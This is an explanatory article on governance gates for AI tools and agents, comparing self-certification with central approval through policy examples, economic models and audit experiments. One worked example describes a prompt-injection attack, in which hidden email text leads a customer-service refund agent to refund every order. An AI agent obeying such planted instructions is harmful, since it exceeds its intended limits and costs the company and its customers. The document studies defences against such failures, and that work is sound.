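# Self-certification and central approval as controls on adopting AI tools and agents

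## Two ways to decide whether an AI tool may be used

Many organisations that let their staff use artificial intelligence (AI) require a check, or gate, before a team first uses an AI tool in real work. An AI tool can leak confidential data or give wrong advice, and one that acts in other software can also move money or delete records. The gate has two basic designs. Under a *self-certification gate*, the team that wants to use the tool declares that it meets set conditions and may then proceed without anyone else's approval. Under *central approval*, a committee or office outside the team must approve the tool first, and the work waits until it does.

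Self-certification and central approval can both let harmful uses through and stop or delay good ones, so the practical question is how often each does so. Few researchers have compared them directly for AI, so much of the evidence comes from older controls in software operations, information security and medical research.

### One request, two routes

Suppose a retailer's customer service team wants software that reads incoming customer email, looks up the order and issues a refund if the retailer's rules allow it. This software would be an *AI agent*, an AI system that takes actions through other software, such as sending messages, changing records or running code. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes agents, which can try to carry out a task, from generative AI, which produces text or images on request, such as a description of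 the task.

Under self-certification, the retailer writes down its conditions in advance. It might require that the agent can refund at most £50 per order, that customer data stays in systems the company already trusts, that a log the agent cannot alter records every action, that a named person can switch the agent off, and that the team has tested it with hostile emails as well as ordinary ones. The team leader ticks each condition, signs the form and files it in a register. Nobody else has to read the form, so the agent can start the same afternoon.

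Suppose one of the team's answers is wrong because it tested the agent only on ordinary complaints. A month later, someone sends an email with hidden text that instructs the agent to refund every order on the account, an attack known as prompt injection, and the agent issues the refunds. The company finds out when its accounts do not balance. It might find out sooner through an *audit*, which checks afterwards whether declarations were true, either in all cases or in a random sample. An auditor would ask for the test records and see that the team had tested only ordinary complaints. The register shows who declared what, which helps the company correct the team, but the money may be gone by then.

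Under central approval, the team starts with a request. In Digital Government Hub's *AI Governance Handbook*, a template for public agencies, the team takes its proposal to a chief AI officer, who first estimates the risk based on whether the people affected can opt out and how severe the harm could be. If the risk calls for a full review, the team completes an impact assessment and the vendor completes a fact sheet about the system. The chief AI officer and the cybersecurity office then approve the proposal, refuse it or recommend changes. If they approve it, the agency publishes the assessment and fact sheet in an inventory of its AI systems, and the team reports yearly on data use and results. A retailer could use the same process but would probably skip publishing the documents.

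These reviewers can be wrong too. They work largely from what the team and the vendor wrote, so if the form is marked "tested" and nobody asks how, the agent goes live with the same flaw and the reviewers' approval. If they refuse a sound agent, or take so long that the team gives up, staff keep issuing refunds by hand, and no incident report will record that loss.

Self-certification can also stop good work, because a team that cannot truthfully say it meets a badly written condition has nobody to argue with. Someone must also interpret the conditions. The Canadian guide recommends that a person confirm any action by which an agent spends money, unless the likely impact is low and the action is trivially reversible. The service team and the finance department could disagree in good faith about whether a £50 refund is trivially reversible. Self-certification lets the team decide, while central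 approval leaves the decision to the office.

### Controls that are easily confused with these

*Peer review* is approval by a second person close to the work, such as an engineer on a neighbouring team who reads the agent's settings and test results. It differs from self-certification because the team cannot proceed alone, and from central approval because the reviewer knows the work well and may share the team's manager and deadlines.

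Some schemes that look like self-assessment still include an approval step. Under the procedure in the Australian Government's *Threshold assessment outcome*, an assessing officer who finds every risk low may recommend skipping the full assessment, but an approving officer must review that recommendation and agree. Other schemes sort uses into *risk tiers*, and all uses in a tier receive the same depth of review. The NSW Government's *AI for public servants* describes one such scheme, which uses a 16-question form with built-in scoring.

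A list of pre-approved tools, or allowlist, is central approval done once and then reused. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation describes one in the AI policy it released with its *Official information request* (2025), a reply to a member of the public. The ministry blocks all AI systems by default and opens access to those on its list. Staff who want another one apply to the Head of Digital and Insights, and the ministry considers it after a cyber, information and privacy risk assessment. Staff need no further permission to open a listed tool, but conditions still apply. Only Microsoft's Copilot may receive information that is not already public, and no AI system may make a business decision. The rule against business decisions would probably exclude the refund agent, whichever product the team built it on.

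A ban provides no ordinary way to get approval. Sonoma County, California, has several bans in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies Use Authorizations and Restrictions*, which it updated in April 2026. One prohibits AI chatbots on the county's public websites because their answers can be inaccurate or misleading.

### Approving a tool and approving a use

Approving a tool means accepting where its data goes, whether the vendor trains its models on that data, and the terms of the contract, while approving a use means allowing a particular team to do a particular task with the tool. Sonoma County separates these decisions. Its information systems department and its lawyers vet each product, and the head of each department must then authorise staff to use it. Ofqual's *OFQ-00020 Use of AI Agents* applies the same separation to agents at England's exams regulator. Ofqual has approved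 one product for building agents, Microsoft Copilot Studio, but still wants each proposed production use to go to a review board before development starts.

NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) announced a registry of 19 suppliers of software that transcribes and summarises consultations. The suppliers certify their own products, but the *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*, which has since grown to 30 suppliers, leaves all assurance and decisions about use to the local NHS organisation. "Self-certified" therefore describes the vendor's claim about the tool, and a hospital team may still need a committee's approval to use it.

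One approval can cover a drafting chatbot for some time, because a person normally reads the output before acting on it. An agent's risk depends on what it can access and do, which keeps changing. The refund agent might begin by drafting refunds for a person to confirm, then gain the right to issue them up to £50, then up to £200. Each change is small, but together they can leave the company running an agent with permissions its reviewers never assessed.

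An agent can also cause problems through the systems it connects to. The Canadian guide gives an illustrative case of a service agent that drafts replies and routes cases but is not meant to close them. During a surge, tickets begin to close anyway because the ticketing system can treat certain replies and routings as a resolution. Some clients get incomplete service, and staff have to reopen their cases. A reviewer who had examined the agent without the ticketing system could easily have approved it.

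The vendor can also replace the model underlying a tool. The Georgia Technology Authority, the American state's technology agency, warns employees in its *Generative AI Guidelines for Responsible Use* (2025) that approval of one version of a model does not necessarily cover other versions, and that the agency can revoke an approval. Sonoma County requires the vendor of one transcription and search product to report any change of AI provider, so that the county can vet the new technology before it handles county data. Agents also appear in software that staff already have. The UK government's *AI Insights* (2026) describes them as increasingly embedded in everyday programs.

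The Canadian advice is to reassess an agent whenever its tools, data sources, permissions or scope change. This is difficult under both central approval and self-certification. A central office has to hear about every change and find time to review it. A new self-certification takes little effort, but the team must first notice the change, and a vendor's unannounced model update is easy to miss.

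### What counts as a mistake

Four outcomes make a deployment dangerous. The first is a data leak. Jay McMaster's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, the US Department of the Interior's rules of February 2026, defines a leak as sharing or processing data outside an approved "trust boundary", which encloses the systems that the department trusts with that data. By that definition, the refund agent leaks data as soon as it passes a customer's email to an unapproved outside service, even if no stranger reads it.

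The second is a harmful decision about a person. Sonoma County's *9-6 Information Technology Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) bars staff from using AI to narrow down job applicants or decide on health care or benefits. A refund agent that turns down valid claims from people who write poor English would do the same kind of harm on a smaller scale. The third is destructive action, such as the agent wiping order records or paying out hundreds of refunds overnight. The last is a breach of law, which can happen even when the tool works perfectly. Sonoma's policy gives the example of call transcription, which may violate California's criminal law on recording two-party conversations.

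A *missed danger* is a harmful deployment that goes ahead because it passed the gate or never went through it. A *wrongful block* is a beneficial use that the gate blocks or that a team abandons because of the gate. A delay before approval is a smaller harm of the same kind. *Bypass* is the use of a tool that should have gone through the gate but did not, which is what people usually mean by "shadow AI". The Australian Government's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* asserts that restrictive policies drive significant shadow use and recommends that agencies enable access by default where appropriate.

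A control's own records leave out the uses that bypass it, so they can make the less effective control look better. Suppose, with invented rates, that staff attempt 100 dangerous uses. A strict committee stops 90% of the dangerous uses it sees, but staff bypass it for 40 of the 100, so it stops 54 and misses 46. A declaration form stops only 70% of what it sees, but staff bypass it for only 10, so it stops 63 and misses 37. The committee's records would still show only 6 misses out of 60, compared with 27 out of 90 for the form. Real rates could just as well favour the committee, but nobody can tell from the records alone which control stops more.

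### What public bodies have written down

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions requires central approval for sensitive uses of AI tools. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy*, updated in April 2026, staff with a business need may use any AI tool they can reach on the department's devices. They need explicit approval from a governance board before they give a tool personal data, material classified as sensitive, or the department's unpublished code. A significant change in how staff use an approved tool also needs board approval. The refund agent would need board approval from the start, since customer email is personal data, and the team would also have to complete a data protection impact assessment. Staff may request an exception, supported by a business case.

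North Carolina comes close to self-certification. The NC Department of Information Technology's *Use of Publicly Available Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets state employees use public AI tools without asking anyone, provided they complete any state and agency training, register with their work email address, avoid products on the state's high-risk list and enter only publicly available data. They still need permission to download a tool onto a state device or to enter existing state code. The state does not collect a declaration that employees have met these conditions, so an auditor would have no signed statement to test. The refund agent could not run on these terms, because customers' emails are not public data.

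The Alabama Office of Information Technology's *Alabama Generative AI Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) uses both self-certification and central approval. State agencies that adopt generative AI must periodically attest that they still meet the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Contractors must disclose any planned use, which the office must review and authorise in writing before they start. Alabama thus trusts its own agencies more than its contractors. But because the framework is a broad guide to managing risk, an auditor would find it much harder to show that an agency's attestation is false than to check a specific claim, such as that a refund limit is £50.

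### The older gates that supply most of the evidence

A *change advisory board* (CAB) is a committee that approves changes to an organisation's live software systems, such as a new release of the payments program. Its members ask what could break, when the change will go in and how to undo it. Central approval of an agent works in much the same way, since people outside the team decide on software that will act in live systems. But a CAB decides on a single change scheduled for a set date, and when that change fails, the failure often shows up as an outage within hours. An agent that wrongly refuses one refund in fifty could run for months before anyone noticed.

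A *security exception* is recorded permission to depart from a security rule, usually for a limited time. Staff of the County of Monterey in California request one through a service ticket to the IT department. The county may grant it where compliance is not feasible or where a critical function needs a temporary departure. As with an AI gate, the person asking describes the risk and the safeguards. But someone requesting an exception has already conceded that the plan breaks a rule, while a team asking to use an AI tool may not be breaking any. An exception with an expiry date also has to be reviewed again if it is to continue, whereas an AI approval is reviewed again only if the designers of the gate require it.

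An *institutional review board* (IRB) is the American name for a committee that must approve research on human beings before it starts. The board weighs the risks to participants against the value of the research and checks how researchers will obtain informed consent. It can approve a study, require changes or refuse. Like the reviewers of an AI tool, it relies heavily on the applicants' written plan, and researchers normally need its approval before they change that plan. But a study has a protocol and usually an end date, and most participants know they are in one. The retailer's customers may not know that an agent is reading their email, and the agent has no set end date.

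## What theory predicts about errors, delay and honesty

Change advisory boards and ethics committees both let someone outside the team veto a project. In the 1980s, economists modelled how an extra veto changes the number of good and bad projects that go ahead, and their model gives a first estimate of how central approval and self-certification differ. It leaves out staff who bypass approval, requests that wait in a queue and teams that make false declarations, any of which can matter more than the veto.

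### One veto or two

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organising people who screen projects and sometimes misjudge them. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every screener approves it, while in a *polyarchy* one approval is enough. Sah and Stiglitz first used the model to compare central planning with free markets, but its arithmetic applies to any group that has to tell good proposals from bad ones.

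Suppose two screeners judge independently, and each passes 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. If both must approve, they pass 64% of the good projects (0.8 × 0.8) and 9% of the bad ones (0.3 × 0.3). If either may approve, a project fails only when both reject it, so they pass 96% of the good projects (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) and 51% of the bad ones (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). Neither rule improves the screeners' judgement. Compared with using one screener, requiring both approvals lets through fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones, and accepting either approval has the opposite effect.

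Whether a second veto is worthwhile depends on how common bad projects are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose staff make 1,000 requests to use AI tools and 20 of them are dangerous. Two screeners who must both approve a request stop about 4 more dangerous uses than a single screener does, but they also stop about 157 more good ones, because 980 of the requests are good. The second veto is worthwhile only if the harm from the average dangerous use is more than 37 times the benefit from the average good one. That could easily be true of agents that move money, but it probably isn't true of a tool that tidies up meeting notes.

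Extra reviewers can reduce both kinds of mistake if the organisation is willing to pay for them. Three independent screeners who decide by majority would pass 90% of good projects and 22% of bad ones, better than the lone screener on both counts. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) credits Christensen and Knudsen with showing that intermediate structures can achieve combinations of errors that pure hierarchies and polyarchies cannot, though they require consulting more people. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, modelled how large a committee should be when evaluation is costly.

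Central approval of AI tools resembles a hierarchy of two screeners, because the team must think a tool is worth proposing and the office must then agree. Under self-certification, the team is the only screener. The system becomes a polyarchy when several teams can each adopt the same tool. If three teams independently consider a dangerous transcription service, and each has a 30% chance of approving it, the chance that at least one adopts it is 66%. Central approval has a similar weakness if a refused team can try again with a different reviewer.

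The model assumes that screeners are interchangeable and all want the right answer. It therefore leaves out differences in knowledge and incentives, which matter a great deal for self-certification. A team that certifies its own refund agent knows more about it than any outside reviewer, because the team wrote the £50 limit into the settings and chose the test emails. It also has a stake in approval, because it gets the benefit of the agent while customers and the rest of the company bear much of the harm. Such a team might notice 80% of its dangerous uses, compared with the 70% that the screener above rejects, but still go ahead with half of those it notices. It would then pass 60% of dangerous uses, twice the screener's 30%.

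Research on investment funds supports the idea that people close to the work know more, at least about some things. Garavito (2008), in *Organizational Diseconomies in the Mutual Fund Industry*, found that decentralised funds did better with companies that investors must judge from "soft" information, such as an impression of the management, while centralised funds did better with those they can judge from "hard" information, such as published figures. An AI gate involves both kinds of information. A central office can compare a vendor's contract with the company's data rules as well as anyone, but it will struggle to judge whether tired staff will really read an agent's drafts before sending them.

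### A test on 609 investment funds

No one tested the model on a large scale for 25 years, mainly because organisations rarely keep records of the good projects they turned down. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) avoided this problem by studying US mutual funds, which must disclose their holdings. The data covered 609 funds and 153,457 decisions to buy a stock between late 2004 and early 2007.

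Csaszar used analysts' reports to sort the funds into those with one manager, those whose managers each bought on their own authority, and those whose managers had to agree. A fund made an error of commission if it bought a stock that then did worse than the average of the stocks it could have bought, and an error of omission if it passed over one that did better than that average. Csaszar scored each fund's errors against those of 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the same set of stocks, so that funds of different sizes could be compared.

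The results fit the theory. Funds with several managers who each acted alone bought about 26 stocks a quarter, compared with 16 at funds where managers had to agree. The funds whose managers acted alone also missed fewer good stocks and bought more bad ones. Single-manager funds fell in between, although the difference between them and the funds that required agreement could be due to chance.

Structure alone explained less than 1% of the variation in either error, though stock prices are so hard to predict that a larger effect would have been surprising. The two errors offset each other almost exactly, so no structure had a lower total than the others, or than picking stocks at random. Which error a structure reduces makes no difference to a fund, which loses as much by missing a dollar of gain as by losing a dollar. It would matter to an organisation for which one error is much worse, and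 Csaszar presumes that a typical IT department worries more about leaking sensitive information than about missing a good innovation. If so, the theory supports more vetoes in such a department.

This evidence has limits. Only 52 of the funds were decentralised, and the structures were not randomly assigned. When a report named several managers but gave no details of how they worked together, Csaszar assumed that they had to agree. Fund managers also have no obvious reason to prefer one error to the other, whereas an AI team may suffer much more from a refusal than from harm to customers.

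Structure made no detectable difference to errors in selling. Fund managers told Csaszar that they deliberate over purchases but sell semi-automatically, for example when a price falls below a preset level. A committee's veto over AI tools and agents could likewise change very little if its members approve whatever the form recommends.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

The 9% figure for two vetoes holds only if the screeners make their mistakes independently. That is doubtful when the office relies on a form that the team filled in. If the office follows the team's judgement half the time and judges independently the other half, the pair pass 19.5% of bad projects.

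In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models that approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions, all with known correct verdicts. They also proved, for a simplified committee, that requiring unanimous approval lets through more bad cases as the members' errors on those cases become more correlated.

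The models' errors were highly correlated in the experiment. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, pairs of openly available models from different families averaged about 0.6. Repeated runs of the same model came close to 1, and a majority vote among three such runs was barely better than one run. An office that asks one model to review each AI request three times therefore gains almost no accuracy over a single review. It is unclear how far this applies to human committees, because the experiment had no human reviewers and used short questions with definite answers.

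Li and Hai also found that the voting rule mattered more than correlated errors. Choosing the number of required approvals based on how harmful each type of error was reduced average loss by about 13% compared with majority voting. Accounting for correlated errors reduced it by only about 3 more percentage points. An organisation should probably decide how many good uses it would give up to stop one dangerous use before it considers who sits on the committee.

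Enlarging a committee does little to reduce bias if its members think alike. Arbuzov (2026) calculates in *Decision System Engineering* that if twelve people average their scores and their biases have a correlation of 0.9, they remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent people would. Averaging still cuts their random error to 0.29 of one person's, so the group is much more consistent than a single member but almost as biased. The 0.9 is an assumption rather than a measurement of any real panel, but twelve security specialists could easily agree with each other about data leaks and all overlook the same unfair decision about a customer.

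### When staff go round the gate

A simple formula combines bypass, as a share of all uses, with *detection*, the share of dangerous uses a gate stops among those it sees:

share of dangers caught = (1 − bypass) × detection

Under central approval, detection means the committee spots the danger and refuses the use or has the team fix it. Under self-certification, it means the team reads the conditions, realises it cannot truthfully claim to meet them, and stops.

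This example again uses 1,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous, but now counts every use that staff attempt, whether or not they tell anyone. All the rates below are invented. Staff bypass the committee 30% of the time, and it detects 80% of the dangerous requests it reviews. The self-certification form is quicker, so staff bypass it only 5% of the time, but it detects only 50% of the dangerous requests submitted through it. In a third version, the company also audits a random 20% of the declarations that passed, and each audit of a false declaration has an 80% chance of exposing it.

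| Dangerous uses, out of 20 | Committee | Self-certification | Self-certification with audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reach the gate | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stopped before launch | 11.2 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Stopped by an audit after launch | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total caught | 11.2 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Missed | 8.8 | 10.5 | 9.0 |

When staff bypass the committee for 30% of their uses, it catches the most dangers, but by a narrow margin. It loses its lead over self-certification with audits if bypass rises to about 31%, and over self-certification without audits at about 41%. Above 52.5%, even a committee that never makes a mistake will catch fewer dangers than self-certification without audits.

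Both controls also block some useful work. If the committee wrongly refuses 10% of the harmless requests it sees, it blocks about 69. If the form's conditions wrongly stop 4% of the harmless requests submitted on it, they block about 37. The committee then catches 1.7 more dangerous requests than the unaudited form but blocks about 31 more harmless ones, or 18 for each extra dangerous request it catches.

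With only 20 dangerous uses, either design could easily catch two more or two fewer than its average in a given year by chance, so a company could not tell from one year of incidents which gate was better. It would do better to estimate bypass and detection separately, through staff surveys and experiments with audits.

The table overstates the value of audits because it counts a danger caught after launch the same as one caught before. If audits prevent only half the harm on average, the 1.5 dangers they find count as about 0.8, and self-certification with audits scores 10.3. If medical records leak on the first day, an audit a month later prevents almost none of the harm, though it may still stop the next leak. Audits work best when damage builds up slowly, such as when an agent wrongly refuses a few refunds each week.

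The example also assumes that staff are as likely to bypass the committee for dangerous uses as for safe ones, which could be wrong in either direction. A team that expects a refusal has the most reason to avoid the committee. If staff bypass it for half of the dangerous uses, it catches 8 of the 20 and does worse than the unaudited form, even if overall bypass is still 30%. But the most dangerous agents often need access to payment systems or customer records, which somebody in IT has to grant, while anyone can open a chatbot in a browser. If staff bypass the committee for only 15% of dangerous uses, it catches 13.6 and does much better than the form. The formula therefore needs the bypass rate among dangerous uses, which can't be measured by asking staff whether they have ever used an unapproved tool.

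### How long requests wait

One likely reason for bypass is delay. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random, one reviewer handles them in order, and review times vary widely around an average. The mean time from request to decision is then:

mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity here is the number of requests the reviewer could finish in a day if there were always one waiting. A thousand requests in a working year of 250 days is 4 a day. With capacity for 5 a day, the mean time is 1 day. With capacity for 4.2, it is 5 days, and with capacity for 4.05, it is 20 days. The reviewer has enough time to handle every request in all three cases, but idle time can't be saved for busy periods, so a reviewer with almost no spare capacity takes a very long time to clear a backlog.

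If 4 requests arrive each day and each takes 20 days to process, about 80 are open at any time. If 2% of requests are dangerous, about 78 of those 80 are harmless uses that nobody is benefiting from yet.

A real office will not match these figures exactly. If every review took the same time, the 20 days would fall by about half. An office that starts with no backlog would take years to reach the long-run average, so its managers might see turnaround get slightly slower each quarter without realising how much slower it could become. A committee that meets once a month adds about two weeks to the average request, however quickly it works, because each request must wait for the next meeting.

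The model also assumes that nobody gives up. Suppose the office with capacity for 4.05 requests a day loses 30% of them to bypass. Only 2.8 a day arrive, and the mean time drops from 20 days to 0.8. The office could report that it decides most requests within a day, and it would look well run. A short queue may therefore mean either that the office has enough staff or that people have stopped asking. Comparing the requests with network logs and software purchases would help to tell which.

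A crackdown on unapproved tools can therefore overwhelm the approval office. If the company blocks every way of avoiding approval and hires nobody, the mean time to a decision will climb from 0.8 days back towards 20.

AI agents need repeat reviews, which add to the load. At the office with capacity for 4.2 requests a day, the mean time doubles from 5 days to 10 if changes to existing agents add one review every ten days. If they add one every five days, arrivals equal capacity and the queue has no stable length. The number of agents in use will probably grow each year, so an office that keeps up in its first year may fall behind by its third.

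Self-certification has no such queue before launch. Auditing 20% of declarations also takes fewer reviews, at most 190 a year in the example compared with 700 for the committee, although auditing a working system may take longer than reading a form. An audit backlog doesn't delay useful work, but it allows any harm from false declarations to continue for longer.

### When a false declaration pays

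Self-certification relies on people telling the truth even when a lie would be convenient. The economics of law enforcement offers a way to work out how tempting the lie is. In *Crime and Punishment*, reprinted from a 1968 article, Becker (1974) proposed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more by breaking it than by using their time and resources in other ways. For people who care only about the average outcome, a lie is worthwhile when the gain is larger than the chance of detection times the penalty.

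If 20% of declarations are audited at random, and an audit has an 80% chance of exposing a false one, a false declaration has a 16% chance of being detected. To deter it, the penalty must exceed 6.25 times the gain (1 divided by 0.16). If a false declaration is worth £10,000 to a team, the penalty must be equivalent to a loss of more than £62,500 for that team.

A better-known formula sets the fine at the harm divided by the chance of detection. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives the example of an act that does $1,000 of harm and has a 25% chance of detection, which should carry a fine of $4,000. Under that fine, people can still go ahead when their gain is greater than the harm, which makes sense for some kinds of pollution. It makes less sense for declarations, because a team with a valuable use that doesn't meet the conditions can say so and ask for a review.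 The company wants no false declarations, so it should base the penalty on what a team gains by lying.

The gain from a false declaration depends on what happens to teams that answer honestly. Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analysed a system in which people who have done something harmful can report it and pay a fixed amount, or keep quiet and risk a larger penalty. They report only if the fixed amount is no more than the chance of detection times the penalty. At an AI gate, a team that admits a use fails a condition usually has to wait for central review and may be refused. Suppose an agent saves its team £500 a day, approval is certain after the wait, and a lie has a 16% chance of being detected. If the review takes 20 days, honesty costs the team £10,000, so the penalty for lying must exceed £62,500 to deter it. If the review takes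 one day, a penalty of just over £3,125 is enough. Slow central review therefore makes declarations less trustworthy, even those from teams that never go through it.

In the best scheme Kaplow and Shavell found in their model, the authority most often audits people who report no harm, and it audits those who admit the most harmful acts least, or not at all. The company's random sample should likewise come mainly from forms with every box ticked, because a team that lies about its refund agent will hand in a form like that. Many managers would look hardest at the teams that flagged a problem, but those teams have already told the company what it needs to know, and their uses will go to review anyway.

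In Kaplow and Shavell's best scheme everybody tells the truth, which is too much to expect of a real company. *Penalizing Lies and Optimal Monitoring* (2019) relaxes this condition and finds that penalties for detected lies improve behaviour even when some people continue to lie. Audits can therefore improve self-certification without everyone being honest.

### The limits of penalties

In the simplest enforcement models, the cheapest policy is a very large penalty with very few audits. Companies cannot do this, because the harshest penalty they can usually impose on an employee is dismissal. Polinsky and Shavell point out that even the threat of dismissal may not stop a firm's employees from rigging bids. If the largest realistic penalty is worth only twice what a team gains by lying, the chance of detection has to exceed 50%. With the same 80% accuracy, the company would have to audit more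 than 62.5% of declarations, or nearly 600 a year in the example, and it might as well review most uses before they start.

For psychological reasons, more audits may also work better than harsher penalties. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believed that changing the chance of conviction affects crime more than changing the punishment, though none of the prominent theories explained why.

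Mistakes by auditors weaken deterrence in both directions. If an auditor sometimes clears a false declaration, lying becomes safer. If an auditor sometimes condemns a true one, honesty becomes less safe, and the difference between the two shrinks. In Polinsky and Shavell's formula, a lie pays when:

gain > (1 − false clearances − false accusations) × audit rate × penalty

If auditors check 20% of declarations, wrongly clear 20% of the false ones they check and never condemn a true one, the penalty must again be 6.25 times the gain. If they also wrongly condemn 10% of the true declarations they check, the penalty must be 7.1 times the gain.

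Polinsky and Shavell (2008), writing about legal rules in general in *law, public enforcement of*, explain that false accusations also discourage people from worthwhile activities and lead others to take excessive precautions. A team that could lose its bonus because an auditor reads "adequate testing" differently may test a harmless tool for months, or drop it. Heavy penalties for breaking vague conditions therefore create wrongful blocks under self-certification. Specific conditions, such as the £50 refund limit, avoid most of this problem.

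The company also has to choose between punishing the false declaration and waiting to punish the harm. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. If the authorities always find out, a $1 million fine for using the tank gives the owner the same incentive to replace it as a $10 million fine when it ruptures, but the owner is more likely to be able to pay the smaller fine. A company should likewise penalise a team for declaring tests that it never ran, whether or not anyone has sent the agent a hostile email. The penalty can then be smaller, and the company doesn't have to wait until it has lost money.

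The same reasoning applies to bypassing the process. If the company audits only the forms it receives, a team that files no form faces no audit. A strict declaration with heavy penalties could then lead the least honest teams to stop filing forms, unless the company also looks for undeclared tools.

Penalties do little about honest mistakes. The team in the earlier example that tested its refund agent only on ordinary complaints may have believed that this was enough. A large penalty might make such a team check its answers more carefully, but the team will not test for hidden instructions in emails if it has never heard of them. In the worked example, 9.5 dangerous uses pass the self-certification form. If half of those come from lies and the penalty deters all the lies, the form and the audits together catch 15 of the 20 dangerous uses. If all 9.5 come from honest mistakes, the penalty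 changes nothing and they catch 11. A condition that names the test to run and includes sample emails would help an honest team more than a larger fine would.

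## Experiments on committees and on self-certification

The detection rates in the example of 1,000 requests were only illustrative, and an organisation can't easily get real ones from its own records. Researchers have worked around this, mostly outside AI, by planting bad requests, having two parties judge the same request separately, and sending someone to check whether a declaration was true.

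### A fictitious device and three real boards

In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, made up a medical device company and asked real ethics boards to approve experiments on people. Kutz (2009) described the results to a House subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*.

The company consisted of a mailbox and some made-up officials. Investigators with no medical expertise had used information from the internet to design its product, an implant to help women heal after surgery. The implant matched several examples of "significant risk" devices in guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies normally need the FDA's approval as well as a board's before they test such a device on people. The investigators deliberately left parts of the research plan vague and forged a CV and a medical licence for the lead researcher.

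They sent the plan to three independent IRBs, private boards that review research for other organisations. One approved it. ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified that board as Coast IRB of Colorado.

Coast asked for only minor edits, mainly to make the consent form readable at a fifth-grade level. The investigators rewrote the form with more material from the internet, and all seven board members voted yes. According to the minutes, the device was "probably very safe" and needed no risk assessment. The board had relied on the company's false statement that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. A quick search of the FDA's public database would have found no clearance. The plan also mentioned earlier tests on animals, but Coast never asked to see the results.

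Another board did ask for the animal results. The third asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions, and about the timing and location of the tests. The investigators didn't know enough to invent convincing answers, so they withdrew. When they later called the two boards, a manager at one said she had worried that the device could cause infection or even sepsis. A member of the other board called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and said the members had voted unanimously to reject it.

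All three boards received false documents. Two stopped the plan by asking for evidence, but none of the three questioned the CV or the medical licence. Those two caught the danger because the plan looked unsafe, and they might have missed an equally dangerous device with a more convincing plan. An AI office would likewise have to ask for the refund agent's test results, not just accept the team's statement that it had tested the agent.

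One approval from three boards is too little data to estimate a miss rate. Even if the investigators had picked the boards at random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. But they searched online for independent boards and chose three whose initial paperwork looked light, which probably made approval more likely. They also tested only deliberate fraud, which may be easier or harder to catch than an honest applicant's mistake. And they submitted no sound plans, so we can't know from this test whether the two boards that refused approval would also have blocked good research.

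The way they chose the boards was realistic in one respect, because a dishonest applicant would also look for an easy one. Applicants can't do this in a company with a single AI office, but they may be able to if each division runs its own. Coast was an established board. More than 70 real research organisations had named it as a reviewer in filings with the health department, and it had approved drug trials for major pharmaceutical companies.

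### A declaration that officials approved without checking

GAO also tested a control closer to self-certification. Before an organisation can receive federal money for research on people, it must file an "assurance" with the Department of Health and Human Services, declaring that it will follow ethical principles and federal rules and naming the IRB that will review its research. GAO's fictitious company named a fictitious IRB, which GAO had registered with the department through an online form. ProPublica found that one of GAO's fake boards gave its address as Chetesville, Arizona, and listed a Timothy Wittless and an Alan Ruse among its staff.

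The department approved the assurance based on an online application and a faxed signature, and added the company to a public directory. The law required officials to consider whether the named board was adequate, but they told GAO that they checked applications for completeness and minimum standards, not for whether the information was true. Three employees handled about 300 board registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, or nine or ten a day per employee.

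Applicants for an assurance must wait for approval, so the process is not pure self-certification, but here the approval added almost no scrutiny. GAO filed only one false application, so the rate at which other false applications were approved is unknown, though it was probably high given how officials described their work.

The officials said more checks would not be worthwhile even if they had more staff. They expected a false statement to come to light when the organisation applied for funding. But other people can rely on an approval in the meantime. GAO's company put its assurance number on its website, and staff at one of the boards that turned down the device said the number had made the company more credible. An approval without checks can therefore do more harm than a plain declaration, because people reading a declaration at least know they have only the applicant's word.

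### Researchers who judged their own studies

Honest applicants make mistakes too, and a pilot at ten American universities gives some idea of how often. US rules exempt some low-risk research, including many surveys and classroom studies, from ordinary ethics review. Researchers normally ask their university's institutional review board (IRB) to confirm that a study qualifies. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of federal agencies and research institutions that tries to reduce paperwork, built an online form that would let researchers decide for themselves whether a study was exempt. Its questions closely followed the government's flowcharts.

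Between 2014 and 2017, the pilot put 542 studies through the form, and each university's IRB judged the same studies independently. Schneider and McCutcheon reported the results in 2018, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research* summarises them.

The form gave a final answer for only 264 of the 542 studies, just under half. The software set aside roughly 30% because they involved children, prisoners, the researcher's own students or something else that might need a closer look, and another 120 because the answers suggested that the researcher had trouble with the official definitions of "research" or "human subjects". The form and the IRB agreed on 81% of the 264, which leaves about 50 disagreements.

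The association suggests that agreement might have been as high as 94% if two groups of cases were excluded. The first is at least 10 cases in which a university had stricter rules than the government. Excluding these seems fair, because nobody had written those rules into the form. The second is up to 23 cases in which researchers misunderstood the exemption categories. These should stay in when judging self-certification, because an honest team can make a false declaration by misunderstanding a condition. With only the stricter-rule cases excluded, agreement is about 85%.

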